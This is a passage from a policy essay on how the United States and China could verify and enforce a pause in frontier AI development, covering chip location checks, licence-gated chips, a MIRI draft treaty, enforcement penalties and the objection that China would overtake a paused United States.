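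These figures come from one example in a theoretical model, so the exact months mean little. But the mechanism is a good reason to prefer the hardwired pause to an agreement that freezes training but lets countries keep accumulating chips. The hardwired pause would stop the growth in training hardware, leaving more efficient algorithms as the main threat.

### Other ways to check and enforce

Governments could start with measures that don't require a new kind of chip, such as a **location check**. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. This could expose smuggling, which matters because export controls on AI chips are difficult to target well, as CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) notes. A location check wouldn't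 reveal whether a chip was training a model.

**Built-in licences** would go further. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a chip that generates a random 128-bit number and works only if it receives a licence for that number, signed with an authority's private key. The chip checks the signature against a public key fixed in its circuits. Reusing an old licence would be practically impossible, because the chance of a new number matching an old one would be negligible even if a million chips each needed about 2,000 licences a day for five years. The authority could enforce a pause by refusing to issue more licences. However, chips already in use don't have this circuit, and the United States and China would have to agree on who holds the key.

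Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, have drafted a treaty. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips, verify their use and restrict dangerous research, while keeping current applications available. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher proposes an international body to monitor these measures, but accepts that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless from dangerous work.

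| Approach | What it could catch or prevent | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspection | Training on declared chips | Undeclared sites |
| Location checks | Smuggled or missing chips | What a chip is doing |
| Built-in licences | Unauthorised use of new chips | Chips already sold |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and banned research | Harmless and dangerous research can look alike |
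| Hardwired pause | Growth in training hardware | Old chips and more efficient algorithms |

MIRI's approach addresses efficiency more directly than the hardwired pause because it restricts research as well as hardware, but it would also require more surveillance. The two could be combined, with the treaty's inspectors monitoring old chips until inference-only chips had replaced them.

Detection is useful only if somebody can respond. Scher discusses sanctions and, as a last resort, destroying the infrastructure. Sanctions might deter a small country, but an attack on data centres in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a less dangerous penalty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries couldn't import advanced chips unless an international agency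 had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This would be effective against countries that depend on imported chips, but it would have little effect on the United States, and less and less on China as its own chip industry improved.

Nuclear agreements show that rivals can accept inspections. *Who Can Say No?* cites the 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But those inspectors were counting missiles, which have no everyday use, whereas an AI chip can switch between serving customers and training a forbidden model.

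*AI breakout time* takes the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as its model. That deal limited Iran's enrichment programme so that the country would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, which gave other governments time to react. The essay argues for pausing AI development early, because more capable models speed up work on their successors and so shorten the time a cheater needs. But even good verification can't make a government want to keep its own promises. The United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

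### The China objection

The commonest objection to a pause is that China would make it pointless. The objection has three premises:

1. China wouldn't agree to pause.
2. If it did agree, nobody could check that it had stopped.
3. If the United States paused and China didn't, China would overtake it.

The objection holds only if the third premise and at least one of the other two are true. If China couldn't overtake the United States during a pause, its refusal or cheating would matter much less.

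Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development so far. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The same weekend, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The dialogue is far short of a treaty, but it gives the two countries a starting point. The IFP, the think tank that proposed shifting research towards safety at set thresholds, recommends using it to prepare verification measures.

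China has shown interest in international institutions. Its top diplomat said in 2026 that the country was "accelerating the establishment of a global AI cooperation organization", according to Semafor's *View*. This doesn't mean China would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. Chinese observers also have doubts about American motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from a Fudan University centre, notes that Anthropic called for a pause days after reportedly filing for a stock market listing at a valuation near $1 trillion.

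Amodei considers the more ambitious global agreements unlikely. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes several levels of agreement he thinks leaders could attempt. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He argues that each country would give up relatively little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

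The first premise is therefore probably true today of a long pause, but less clearly true of narrower agreements. The premise is at least as true of the United States under Trump. American voters may be more receptive than their president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. Holliday thinks politicians' views could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure.

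Countries could, to some extent, check a pause on large training runs if it lasted only a few years. Fithian says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so it would have to divert a large share of its chips to push the frontier forward, and foreign intelligence agencies would be looking for signs of this. Checking gets harder each year as algorithms improve and China makes more of its own chips. A country that wants a verifiable pause therefore has a reason to start counting chips soon, even if it expects to negotiate for years.

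**Whether China would overtake.** ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the US, but estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow closely. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that American companies have already shown to work, and sometimes benefit from leaks or theft. If the American companies slow down, the Chinese ones have less to copy. Gan's model also includes this effect, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

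The effect on the American lead over China also depends on the form of the slowdown. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on computing power or automated research to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If American companies instead held finished models back for six more months, the gap might hardly change, because Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. But that delay wouldn't slow development inside the American companies, where the July attack began.

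Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks computing power is a better measure of the US lead over China than months, and puts the American advantage at about nine to one. Computing power becomes more valuable as AI systems take over research, because each chip can then do some of a researcher's work. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its chips while American companies remain rivals. If five American companies split the nine units equally, each would have 1.8 to China's one. That margin would be much thinner, and smuggling or weaker export controls could shrink it further.

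These arguments support a unilateral slowdown of several months, perhaps longer if export controls hold and American companies protect their weights from theft, but not stopping alone for a decade. Lifland expects the safety work to take far longer than the American lead would last, so he thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary. If Amodei is right that another year or two would greatly reduce the danger, the United States could gain much of the benefit without such an agreement.
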